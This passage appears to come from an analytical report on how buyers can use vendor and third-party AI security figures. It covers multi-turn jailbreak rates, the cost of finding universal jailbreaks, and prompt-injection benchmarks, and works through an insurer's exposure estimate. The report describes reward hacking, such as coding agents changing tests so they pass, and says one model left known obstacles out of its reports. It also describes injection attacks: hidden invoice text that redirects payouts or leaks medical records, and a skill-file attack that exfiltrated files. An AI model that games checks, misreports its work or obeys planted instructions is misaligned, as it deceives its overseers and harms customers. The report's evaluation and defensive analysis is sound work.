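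The cheaper GPT-5.4 models, Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%), did better than the flagship (24.68%). Conley and Chang don't explain why. A less capable model might sometimes fail to produce the harmful answer an attacker wants, which would count as resistance, but that is a guess.

Turning on reasoning mode cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47% in otherwise identical tests. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the researchers had found no benchmark or model card that showed this kind of variation, but Anthropic had reported prompt-injection results with and without thinking in February. Reasoning doesn't always help, as the browser results for Claude Opus 4.8 showed.

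Cisco tested all the models without a system prompt or product filters and used deliberately difficult prompts, so its rates don't predict how often a deployed product will fail. Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails reduce the risk but that the underlying model limits what any product can achieve. Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models found a similar pattern, with multi-turn rates two to ten times the single-turn rates.

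### Two triggers for a review

Conley and Chang base rules on their results that a company could apply to each new version. The first covers the three attack procedures and the three types of content with the highest success rates. If any of these success rates rises by more than 3 points between releases, the company could hold the new version for review. The second flags any model whose single-turn and multi-turn success rates differ by more than 15 points.

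The 3-point threshold is probably too small for the way they propose to use it. They chose it to exceed the largest margin of error on any model's single-turn score, 2.11 points. That margin is for a score based on all 2,006 prompts. A score for one procedure or content type is based on fewer prompts, so its margin is usually larger, and a comparison between two releases includes the error in both scores.

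If a category has 200 prompts and attacks truly succeed 30% of the time against both the old and the new version, chance alone would produce a rise of more than 3 points about one time in four. With six such categories, treated as independent, at least one false alarm would occur about 83% of the time. Shrinking the 95% margin to 3 points would require about 1,800 prompts per category for each version. Running identical prompts on both versions helps, because they tend to fail on many of the same prompts, but a company with small categories should still expect frequent false alarms. That may be acceptable if an alarm only means that someone reads the transcripts, but an alarm would be a poor reason to reject a model automatically.

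The 15-point rule flags eight of the 15 models. One is Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest failure rate in conversations but is flagged because its single-turn rate was much higher. Claude Opus 4.5 passes, although its rate rose fivefold, and a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests would also pass. The rule helps identify misleading single-turn scores, but it needs a separate limit on the multi-turn rate, which Conley and Chang don't propose.

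### What it means to find no jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures robustness by estimating how many dollars an attacker with its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak here is an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its announcement of July 29, 2026, describes how FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four models. The announcement doesn't name a funder.

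| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyber attacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; above $14,000 |

FAR.AI points out that developers usually compare a model's safeguards with the previous version's. This can show an improvement, but not whether the new model is secure or how it compares with a rival. xAI reported a 0% success rate for user jailbreaks against Grok 4. FAR.AI's result is for Grok 4.5, a later model, so it doesn't contradict that figure, but a customer who assumed the 0% would carry over would have been badly wrong.

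The results for Fable 5 and Sol depend on how thoroughly FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks against each model. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks (1.8%) and 231 of the expert-guided ones (46%) were universal jailbreaks. A tester who tried only 20 random attacks on Gemini would have had about a 70% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. That tester might have reported that the model resisted the attacks, while an expert would have needed two or three tries to find a universal jailbreak.

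If N independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 random attacks, that is 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker who ran another 1,000 would have a 95% chance of finding a jailbreak. This calculation assumes that the next attacker draws from the same collection of attacks, but FAR.AI left some attacks out on purpose, and the figures don't apply to someone with a new method. The $14,000 is a lower limit that depends on the size of the search, so it would rise if FAR.AI searched for longer and still found nothing.

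Because the threshold is three quarters, an attack that worked on 70% of the requests in a field would not count as universal, although it would be a serious failure. So "none found" does not mean that Fable 5 and Sol refused every request.

Sol's results also show why a buyer can't treat security as a single quality. Sol did as well as any of the four models in FAR.AI's test, yet on the Gray Swan benchmark attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against it as against Opus 5. Filters that block requests for help with weapons or hacking may not stop an agent from following instructions in an email to forward the inbox.

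### Prompt injection and cheating rank the vendors differently

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own results, in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which should make the scores harder to inflate than those on a public benchmark such as AgentDojo.

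UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, gives the chance that at least one of 15 prompt-injection attacks succeeds. It was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, slightly higher for Claude models, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

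This supports Google's claim that Argon resists prompt injection well, but it doesn't confirm the 0.7% from Google's own tests. If 0.7% were the chance of success per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 10% of the time, four times Gray Swan's figure. Google may have used a stronger attacker or counted something else. The benchmark also changes over time. Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's card but 27.0% in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which used a different set of Gray Swan attacks.

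The order changes for reward hacking, where an agent exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding agent might change a test so that it passes instead of fixing the bug. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
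| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Google had the best model for prompt injection and one of the worst for cheating, and its models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so buyers can't infer much from the Google name alone. A model that rarely cheats can still report its work dishonestly. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, left known obstacles out of its reports.

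The tracker also covers misuse for chemical and biological weapons. A single attempt to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards has a 1.4% chance of success for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. These rates can't be compared with Argon's 2.3%, which allows for 15 attempts. iAfrica, also drawing on TechCrunch, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. OpenAI had acknowledged regressions in the model's jailbreak resistance, but checking the size of any decline would require GPT-6 Astra's score on the same benchmark. Because the tracker covers so many models, it may also help customers who have skipped a version.

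### What the testers sell

Cisco and Gray Swan both earn money from the problem they measure. Cisco sells AI Defense, a set of security products for companies that use AI, and uses the same name for its public model leaderboard. Its report helps that business by finding every model vulnerable and advising companies to commission their own multi-turn tests. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the word "collapse" in the report's subtitle, but a weaker reason to doubt the ranking, since Cisco can sell protection for any of these models.

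Gray Swan has closer ties to the companies it ranks. Its *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform and reports a $40 million funding round. Its products include Shade, the attacker used for some of the Claude Opus 4.8 figures, and Cygnal, which monitors and protects AI systems while they run. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers private attack tests and safety training for their models. Gray Swan aims the training at builders of open-weight models, which did worst in the prompt-injection results.

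Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions. The results give some support to this, since it published the 94.3% for Nvidia's model even though it had developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia. On December 2 it added prompt-injection results for a version of that model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", after one of its own products. Gray Swan now appears to be scoring its own work on its own benchmark, so buyers should give that row less weight than the others.

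A developer who pays for Gray Swan's attacks can use them to find and fix weaknesses before release. The model will then have been prepared for that style of attack, even if the private test items are new to it. This could explain some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lead, though they also spend heavily on safety and may have better models.

Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, provides an example of fuller disclosure. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations, and that none came directly from AI developers. Transluce also promises to say when a developer has paid for an evaluation. A buyer who relies on the tracker could ask Gray Swan what share of its revenue comes from the developers it ranks.

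### Many attacks, few ideas

Gray Swan (2025) summarizes a contest held with the UK AI Security Institute, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times. A later contest concentrated on prompt injections that the user wouldn't notice. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and that no model withstood them all. About 8,600 attacks succeeded, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. The paper on the later contest, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

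The success rates in the two contests were 3.4% and 3.2%. The similar rates don't show that models failed to improve, because the contests used different models, goals and rules. Contest participants also copy what works, so thousands of successes may come from far fewer ideas.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained a version of the model on each collection and tested both versions with new attacks. At worst, the attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection and in 11 against the other. That difference is just within the margin of error, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers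 attributed it partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a successful trick tends to reuse it with new wording.

The number of distinct methods and scenarios in a safety test therefore matters more than the number of attempts. The choice of scenarios can greatly change the results. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, which sells AI security and, like Cisco, has an interest in alarming results. But their scenarios imitate the work many buyers have in mind, and a model that scores 2% on one prompt-injection benchmark could still do badly on another.

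## Whether publishing regressions helps buyers

Outside tests usually appear after a model's release, and they cover whatever scenarios their makers chose. When a company has to decide quickly whether to upgrade, the vendor's card is often all it has. The case for reporting regressions in that card rests on five premises:

1. The vendor knows more than the buyer about how well the model resists attacks.
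2. Customers end up on new models whether or not they choose to, because vendors change the default and retire old versions.
3. A comparison with the predecessor in the same test is the most comparable figure in a card.
4. A buyer who learns of a regression can delay the upgrade, restrict the agent or add controls.
5. Vendors will keep publishing regressions.

Most of these claims are fairly sound. The one about vendors is much weaker, because publishing regressions is mostly voluntary and a vendor's competitors don't have to publish theirs.

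### What the vendor knows

A vendor can attack its model for weeks before release, with and without safeguards, and can compare the results with those of the old model. Even when it publishes a score, it keeps most of what it knows private. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers' contained none. For benchmarks that test agents, no report gave the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

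Buyers depend less on vendors for safety results than for agent results. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the agent results in the same collection, but for 0.8% of the safety results. Prompt injection against an agent belongs to both categories, so it's hard to say which figure applies.

Buyers also know things about their own deployments that vendors don't. VentureBeat points out that vendors test models in their own environments with their own system prompts, while each customer has its own prompts, permissions and data. A customer can therefore learn from a regression in the card that the model has changed, but has to work out what the change means for its own agent.

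Whether customers can refuse a new model depends on how they buy it. Those who use a finished product often can't. OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT in August under the old name, and Anthropic sends some Fable 5.2 requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Customers who build on the API can usually choose a version and keep it until the vendor retires it. A published regression can still give customers who can't refuse an upgrade a reason to restrict the agent.

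### How far to trust a comparison with the predecessor

When a table compares a new model with an older one, both results come from the same test, attacker and judge. A weak attacker or a generous judge makes both models look safer, so the vendor has less room to make the new one look good than it has with a single score. The known biases also tend to favour the new model, since testers often develop their attacks against the old one. Because vendors have a commercial reason to prefer good results as well, a reported decline is more believable than a reported improvement of the same size.

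But vendors choose which tests to show. A developer that sees declines on three of ten tests can publish only the other seven without reporting a false figure. Vendors do drop tests from their cards, usually with a reasonable explanation. Anthropic dropped its measure of direct prompt injection from the Opus 4.6 card, arguing that indirect attacks matter more to companies. VentureBeat called this reasoning sound but noted that the removal made year-to-year comparisons harder. OpenAI dropped its search and function-calling test from the Astra card, although the previous model was still some way from a perfect score.

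A buyer can't tell whether a vendor dropped a test because it had become useless or because the result was bad. A list of tests that the vendor fixed in advance would let the buyer tell, but Reuel and colleagues found no link to a preregistered plan for any of their 635 benchmarks. Until vendors publish such lists, buyers can take a reported regression as good evidence that something got worse, but they can infer little from a card that reports none.

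Small declines may also be noise, and the chance of seeing a false one grows with the number of tests. Suppose a new model is exactly as robust as the old one, and the vendor runs independent tests that each have a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant decline by luck. With five tests, the chance of at least one false regression is 1 − 0.975^5, or about 12%. With twenty, it is about 40%. The vendor that runs twenty tests is over three times as likely to report a decline that isn't real, so a buyer who penalizes every reported decline will mostly be penalizing vendors for testing thoroughly. A sensible buyer would look for the same decline in several tests, as happened with Opus 4.8, and treat an isolated one as a reason to ask the vendor for the underlying counts.

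### What buyers and vendors do about a regression

The Opus 4.8 card gave buyers enough information to act on. Those who delayed adopting the model would have waited only 57 days for Opus 5, which reversed most of the decline. A company could also have let the model browse but kept it away from the desktop, a choice buyers can make only when the vendor reports each surface separately. VentureBeat's March article on Opus 4.6 recommends limiting what an agent can reach and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. These controls would have been especially useful on the desktop, where Anthropic's own safeguards didn't reduce the number of broken cases.

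It is unclear whether any buyer delayed or restricted Opus 4.8 because of the regressions its card reported. For now, the main reason to think buyers act on published regressions is that they could. VentureBeat's article on the card quotes two security executives, Carter Rees of Reputation and Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, on why prompt injection is hard to defend against and why customers must now deal with the exposure. The article doesn't report that either company, or any other, delayed or restricted the model. Companies rarely announce such decisions, so some may have acted privately.

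Vendors do change course after they find a regression, but this supports measuring regressions rather than publishing them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own internal tests, and it adjusted the refusal boundaries of the GPT-6.2 models after observing weaker jailbreak resistance. In both cases it acted before the public knew about the problem. The case of Opus 5 is less clear. Anthropic repaired the decline in its next Opus model, but a model released in July must have been well into development in May, and the company would have had reasons to fix the problem anyway. Publication may have added some pressure, since a second bad result in the next card would have been embarrassing. The sequence of events does not show whether that pressure contributed to the fix or whether it was ordinary engineering.

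Publishing a weakness may help attackers, but they can also find weak points without a system card. Anyone who read the Opus 4.8 card learned that repeated attempts are more likely to succeed against a desktop agent, though the card contains success rates, not the attacks themselves. According to VentureBeat, the security firm PromptArmor found a way to steal files through Claude Cowork within days of its launch, about two weeks before the Opus 4.6 card came out. The researchers hid instructions in a file that looked like a "skill" document, and the agent sent confidential files out through Anthropic's own web domain, which the product treated as trusted. The attack worked against both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5.

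The objection to publishing is stronger when a vendor describes an attack technique. OpenAI's Fake Chain-of-Thought attack almost always worked against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI fixed the weakness in a later model, so anyone still using GPT-5.1 when the description appeared had reason to object. A vendor can avoid most of this harm by publishing attack success rates for each surface and withholding working attacks until customers have had time to switch models.

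### Why a firm would publish bad news

Economists have an argument that firms will disclose bad news voluntarily. It goes back to two 1981 papers, one by Paul Milgrom and one by Sanford Grossman. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* considers sellers who know how good their product is when buyers do not. The standard version assumes that a seller can stay silent but can't lie, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers know the seller knows the product's quality.

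Suppose five vendors have attack success rates of 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18% on a test that everyone accepts. Buyers don't know which vendor has which rate, so they assume that any vendor that doesn't publish its rate has the average rate of all the vendors that don't.

| Step | Rates of the silent vendors | What buyers assume about silence | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2%, 6%, 10%, 14%, 18% | 10% | The vendors at 2% and 6% |
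| 2 | 10%, 14%, 18% | 14% | The vendor at 10% |
| 3 | 14%, 18% | 16% | The vendor at 14% |
| 4 | 18% | 18% | Nobody |

The two best vendors publish because buyers would otherwise think them worse than they are. Buyers then think less of the vendors that haven't published, which gives the next best vendor a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst vendor is silent. Buyers can then infer its rate as clearly as if it had published the number. Economists call this process unravelling.

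The same reasoning applies to regressions. If a table has no row for the predecessor model, a sceptical buyer assumes that the comparison went badly, so every vendor whose model improved will include the row. A vendor with a small decline will then include it too, so that nobody suspects a large one. On this theory, Anthropic gained by admitting to a "slight regression" in coding, because customers would otherwise have imagined something worse.

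### Why the theory fits AI models badly

The most damaging problem is that vendors have no common test. VentureBeat describes each lab as having built its own, and Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation their scheme calls for. In the example, the vendor at 18% could choose an easier test, score 4% and publish that. The figure would be true, but buyers who couldn't convert it to the accepted scale would rank the worst vendor above the one that published 6% on that scale. Buyers would then learn little from disclosures that vendors had little reason to fear.

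Testing also costs money. Someone has to build the environments, pay the red-teamers and check the results, and a vendor with bad figures has to deal with the press. If publishing hurts a vendor as much as looking 3 points worse, the process in the table stops early. The vendor at 14% would gain only 2 points by publishing, so it withholds its figure, as does the worst vendor. If publishing hurts as much as looking 5 points worse, the vendor at 10% withholds its figure too.

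Buyers may also be unsure whether a silent vendor has run the test at all. A buyer who saw no attack success rate in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, for example, couldn't tell whether Google had tested that model. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a theoretical paper, shows that unravelling can fail when the audience doesn't know what the sender knows. Suppose buyers think that half of the silent vendors have never tested their models, and that untested models average 10%. If the vendors at 14% and 18% are silent, buyers estimate a silent vendor's rate at (10 + 16) ÷ 2 = 13%. That is better than either vendor's true rate, so both stay silent.

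Inattentive buyers have the same effect. If every vendor has run the test, but half the buyers don't notice when a result is missing and assume the 10% average, buyers' average estimate for the two worst vendors is again 13%.

### How people treat silence in practice

Experiments suggest that this inattention is real. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

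The need for feedback is likely to be a problem for AI buyers. A participant in an experiment can learn from the result and play again a minute later. A company that buys a model with no published prompt-injection figure may never find out whether the model was vulnerable, because companies usually don't notice failed attacks and may not notice successful ones either.

The most famous field evidence comes from restaurants. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied Los Angeles County, which began issuing hygiene grade cards in January 1998 after a television report showed dirty kitchens. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but restaurants hadn't posted the results in their windows. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the cards immediately. Others took months to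 require it, and display was voluntary there until then. Jin and Leslie combined inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants.

| Outcome | Compulsory display | Voluntary display |
|---|---|---|
| Average hygiene score | Up 4.40 points (5.3%) | Up 3.25 points (3.9%) |
| Revenue of A restaurants | Up 5.7% | Up 3.3% |
| Revenue of B restaurants | Up 0.7% | Not clearly different from A |
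| Revenue of C restaurants | Down 1% | Not clearly different from A |

Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its score. Once the cards were compulsory, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. So customers respond to quality information when it is simple and they see it as they choose.

The voluntary column is closer to AI vendors' situation. Restaurants with a B or C did about as well as those with an A, apparently because customers didn't penalize restaurants for not displaying a card. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had stressed the compulsory rule, so people assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. Scores rose almost as much under voluntary display as under compulsory display, but restaurants may have been preparing for the compulsory rule, and Jin and Leslie don't treat the rise as strong evidence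 for unravelling.

The study's best-known result, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness, is now in serious doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from five years to the period from 1983 to 2009. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak before the cards arrived, and cases were already falling. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, defended the result in comparison with California as a whole but conceded that the decline was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too, which is possible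 but would make the claim very hard to test.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but the hospital figures were the main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner and that inspectors hadn't just become more lenient. After the grade cards were introduced, scores bunched sharply at exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought the most plausible explanation was that inspectors were overlooking a violation to lift restaurants into the A range. Those inspectors worked for the county, whereas an AI vendor usually grades its own model, so the temptation to be lenient near a threshold is presumably stronger.

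A missing grade doesn't always mean a bad one. Maricopa County in Arizona adopted voluntary restaurant grades in 2011. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58% of subsequent inspections resulted in a grade posted online. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less, but among those with an A, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones. The researchers think the best restaurants stayed silent to show that they didn't need the grade. A buyer who treated every silent vendor as the worst would sometimes reject a good one.

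How prominently results are displayed also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with Yelp and San Francisco in which posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A "hygiene alert" shown only for restaurants with poor conditions cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that got one were less likely to get another. Anthropic said in a summary that safeguards closed the gap, and put the detailed Opus 4.8 results more than seventy pages later. OpenAI's asterisks on significant declines are more like the alert, though readers still have to find the table.

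### The penalty for candour

VentureBeat's article on the Opus 4.8 card shows that even a sympathetic writer can leave out context that favors a candid vendor. It opens by reporting that attackers hijacked the model in 31.5% of browser attempts without safeguards, but never mentions that the rate for Opus 4.7 was 40.0%. It does say that the rate fell "with each generation", but it starts the series with Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from a different product line.

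The article gives much less space to the results that had worsened. It notes that coding results were worse than Opus 4.7's and credits Anthropic for saying so, but doesn't give the older model's rate. It gives no success rate for computer use, where the decline was largest. In March, the same outlet's article on Opus 4.6 had reported in its opening paragraph that a single attempt in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. A reader who relied on the later article would have worried about browser use, which had become safer, and missed the decline in computer use.

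Press coverage probably led with the browser figure because a large percentage makes a better opening than a change between two small ones, and because most readers have used a browser. A vendor may therefore get bad press for a large figure, whether it rose or fell. It could avoid such coverage by running an easier test.

VentureBeat argues against that conclusion. It calls Anthropic's figure "the one solid piece of ground" in a comparison of four vendors, because OpenAI, Google and Meta gave buyers nothing comparable. It also warns readers not to compare Anthropic's 31.5% with OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, because Anthropic's test used adaptive attackers in a browser and OpenAI's used known attacks through connectors.

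The warning is well founded. GPT-5.5's score converts to an attack success rate of 3.7%, which makes Opus 4.8 look more than eight times as easy to attack. But on the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic reported in July, an attacker had a 5.5% chance of success within 15 attempts against Opus 4.8 and a 20.8% chance against GPT-5.5. Even allowing for Anthropic's interest in that result, a customer who chose between the two models on the headline numbers could easily have picked the more vulnerable one, thinking it was safer.

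Leaving a bad result out of a system card doesn't always protect the vendor, because outsiders can publish it instead. According to VentureBeat's March article, the testing firm Promptfoo found that jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in conversations of several messages. OpenAI's card didn't include this comparison. If independent tests like this become routine, vendors will gain less by omitting figures, because somebody else will publish the weaknesses without the vendor's explanation. This seems a better reason to expect continued disclosure than the theory of unravelling, which requires buyers to be more suspicious than most people are.

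Vendors can also get too much credit for disclosure. VentureBeat's comparison grid records how many surfaces a vendor tested, whether it had a live bounty and whether it admitted a regression. Anthropic does well on all three measures, but they describe how much a vendor has published. A vendor with a weak model could fill every cell and look better than a vendor with a strong model and a short card. Opus 4.8 came with a 244-page card, and it was safer than the previous model as a browser agent but easier to attack as a desktop agent.

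## Using published safety figures to choose and upgrade a model

A hypothetical insurer wants an AI agent to process motor claims. The agent would read documents from claimants and garages, look up the price of parts on suppliers' websites, and enter the results in an old claims program that works only through windows and buttons. Anyone could attack this agent by submitting a claim. For example, a repair invoice could contain hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, to change the bank account for a payout or email out another customer's medical report. The insurer buys a model in June 2026 and considers an upgrade in October.

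### Finding the right rows

The insurer starts by listing every surface through which outside text can reach the agent. VentureBeat recommends the same inventory, with each agent tagged by browser, code, connectors or desktop. The insurer's agent has three surfaces: the browser, the desktop, and documents it opens with a tool. For each one, the insurer looks in the newest system card for a row with the same surface, reasoning mode and safeguards. It converts robustness scores to attack success rates and notes the card's date.

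| Surface | Claude Opus 4.8 (card of May 28) | Claude Opus 4.7 (card of May 28) | GPT-5.5 (card of April 23) | Gemini 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 9.6% within 100 attempts | 6.0% within 100 attempts | 3.7% of known attacks | Untested |
| Browser | 0.5% of attempts | 4.2% of attempts | Untested | Untested |
| Desktop | 5.11% of attempts | 0.61% of attempts | Untested | Untested |

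"Untested" means only that the insurer has no published figure it can use.

All the Claude figures are for models with thinking on, which is how the insurer plans to run its agent. If the insurer turned thinking off to save money, it would need to use a different row of figures. With thinking off and safeguards on, attackers succeeded in 5 of the 14 desktop cases against Opus 4.7 within 200 attempts, compared with 2 with thinking on. The newest Opus model, Opus 5.5, always thinks, though developers can adjust how much effort it applies, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A buyer who sets the effort low should ask which setting the vendor tested.

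The browser and desktop figures also apply only if the insurer gets Anthropic's safeguards. According to VentureBeat, models on the API ship without them, while Anthropic says only that it runs its probes by default in most of its agentic products. Without safeguards, the desktop rates would change only moderately, but the browser rate for Opus 4.8 would be about sixty times the figure in the table. The insurer should ask Anthropic to state in writing whether the safeguards will run in its own set-up. Suppose Anthropic confirms that the probes will run on the desktop agent.

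In the table, Opus 4.7 is harder to attack on the desktop, but Opus 4.8 is harder to attack in the browser. The insurer needs the desktop, but it can avoid using the browser by importing the suppliers' price lists overnight. A price list could also contain an injection, so ordinary software removes everything except part numbers and prices before the agent sees it. Based on the published figures, the older model, Opus 4.7, is then the better choice.

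### Comparing vendors on one test

The table doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 is safer than either Claude model, because OpenAI's 3.7% comes from known attacks delivered through connectors, while Anthropic's document figures come from tests that allowed the attacker up to 100 attempts. In June, the insurer has no published test that ran all the candidates on a desktop. Anthropic's bug bounty covered several vendors but didn't include desktops. The insurer can still choose a Claude model because it has usable evidence for one, but it shouldn't record that Claude outperformed GPT-5.5.

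A buyer choosing in October can make a better comparison using the Gray Swan benchmark in the July card for Opus 5. It covers coding, tool use and computer use, and Anthropic reports results for several vendors' models on the same attacks. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. With fifteen attempts, the success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0%, still lower than the rate for one attempt against Sol.

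The benchmark would also give the insurer a reason not to save money by choosing a smaller OpenAI model. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 20.0% chance of success against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI's own tests had shown only small differences between the three, and in August Luna came out as the hardest to attack through tools. The gap on the Gray Swan benchmark is large enough to matter, especially since some of its scenarios involve a desktop.

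Anthropic ran the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include some. That should favour the other vendors, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the targets in the contest that produced the attacks, and Anthropic warns that its result isn't directly comparable. The insurer should leave that result out, even though it appears in the same chart. From December, a buyer could also check Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker.

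A model with a good overall score can still be weak on the surface a buyer uses most. In October, someone in the insurer's finance department suggests Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's new budget model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the model largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But on a separate Gray Swan benchmark it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. The insurer's agent does most of its work in graphical interfaces, so the model's average across all surfaces would understate the insurer's risk. Haiku 5.5 may be good enough for a company whose agent only sorts incoming mail.

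### Estimating exposure

The insurer can estimate how many attacks will succeed by multiplying the attack success rate by the number of attacks it expects. If ten documents a month contain an injection, the expected number of compromises is 10 × 0.0511 = 0.51 a month with Opus 4.8 and 10 × 0.0061 = 0.06 with Opus 4.7. The formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one compromise.

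| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt, May 2026 card | 5.11% | 0.61% |
| Expected compromises a month | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Chance of at least one in a month | 41% | 6% |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 99.8% | 52% |

Opus 4.7 is by far the better choice on these figures, but the insurer should still expect roughly even odds of a compromise within a year, because the 0.61% risk applies to each of 120 documents.

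The estimate depends heavily on the figure of ten documents, which is a guess. If the real number is 50, every expected count is five times as high. The insurer can improve the guess by logging every suspected injection, though it will miss the ones nobody detects. It should count only documents the agent opens.

The calculation also assumes that each document is a separate attempt by an average attacker, with the same chance of success as in Anthropic's test. The attacker in that test was a specialised tool, so the rates may be too high for an ordinary fraudster who copies a trick from the internet. But the rates come from only 14 cases, and the insurer's claims program, which was not among them, could be easier to attack than any of them.

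The monthly estimate doesn't hold against a persistent attacker. Claimants can submit several claims and see which ones are paid, so an attacker can change the wording until a document works and then reuse it. If one version of a fake invoice works half the time, ten copies sent in a month produce about five compromises. This is ten times the estimate for Opus 4.8 and about eighty times the estimate for Opus 4.7. Once an attacker has a reliable document, neither the published average nor the advantage of the model with the lower rate matters. The insurer should list the number of desktop cases broken within 200 attempts (8 of 14 for Opus 4.8 and 2 of 14 for Opus 4.7) next to the monthly estimates, because these counts better describe the risk from a persistent attacker, the kind it has most reason to fear.

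The May figures soon went out of date. In the July card, 0.25% of desktop attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with probes and thinking on, which works out to 0.025 expected compromises a month. New tests can also make a card outdated even if the model hasn't changed, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. Putting a date beside every figure makes it easier to notice when a newer one exists.

### Adding the harm

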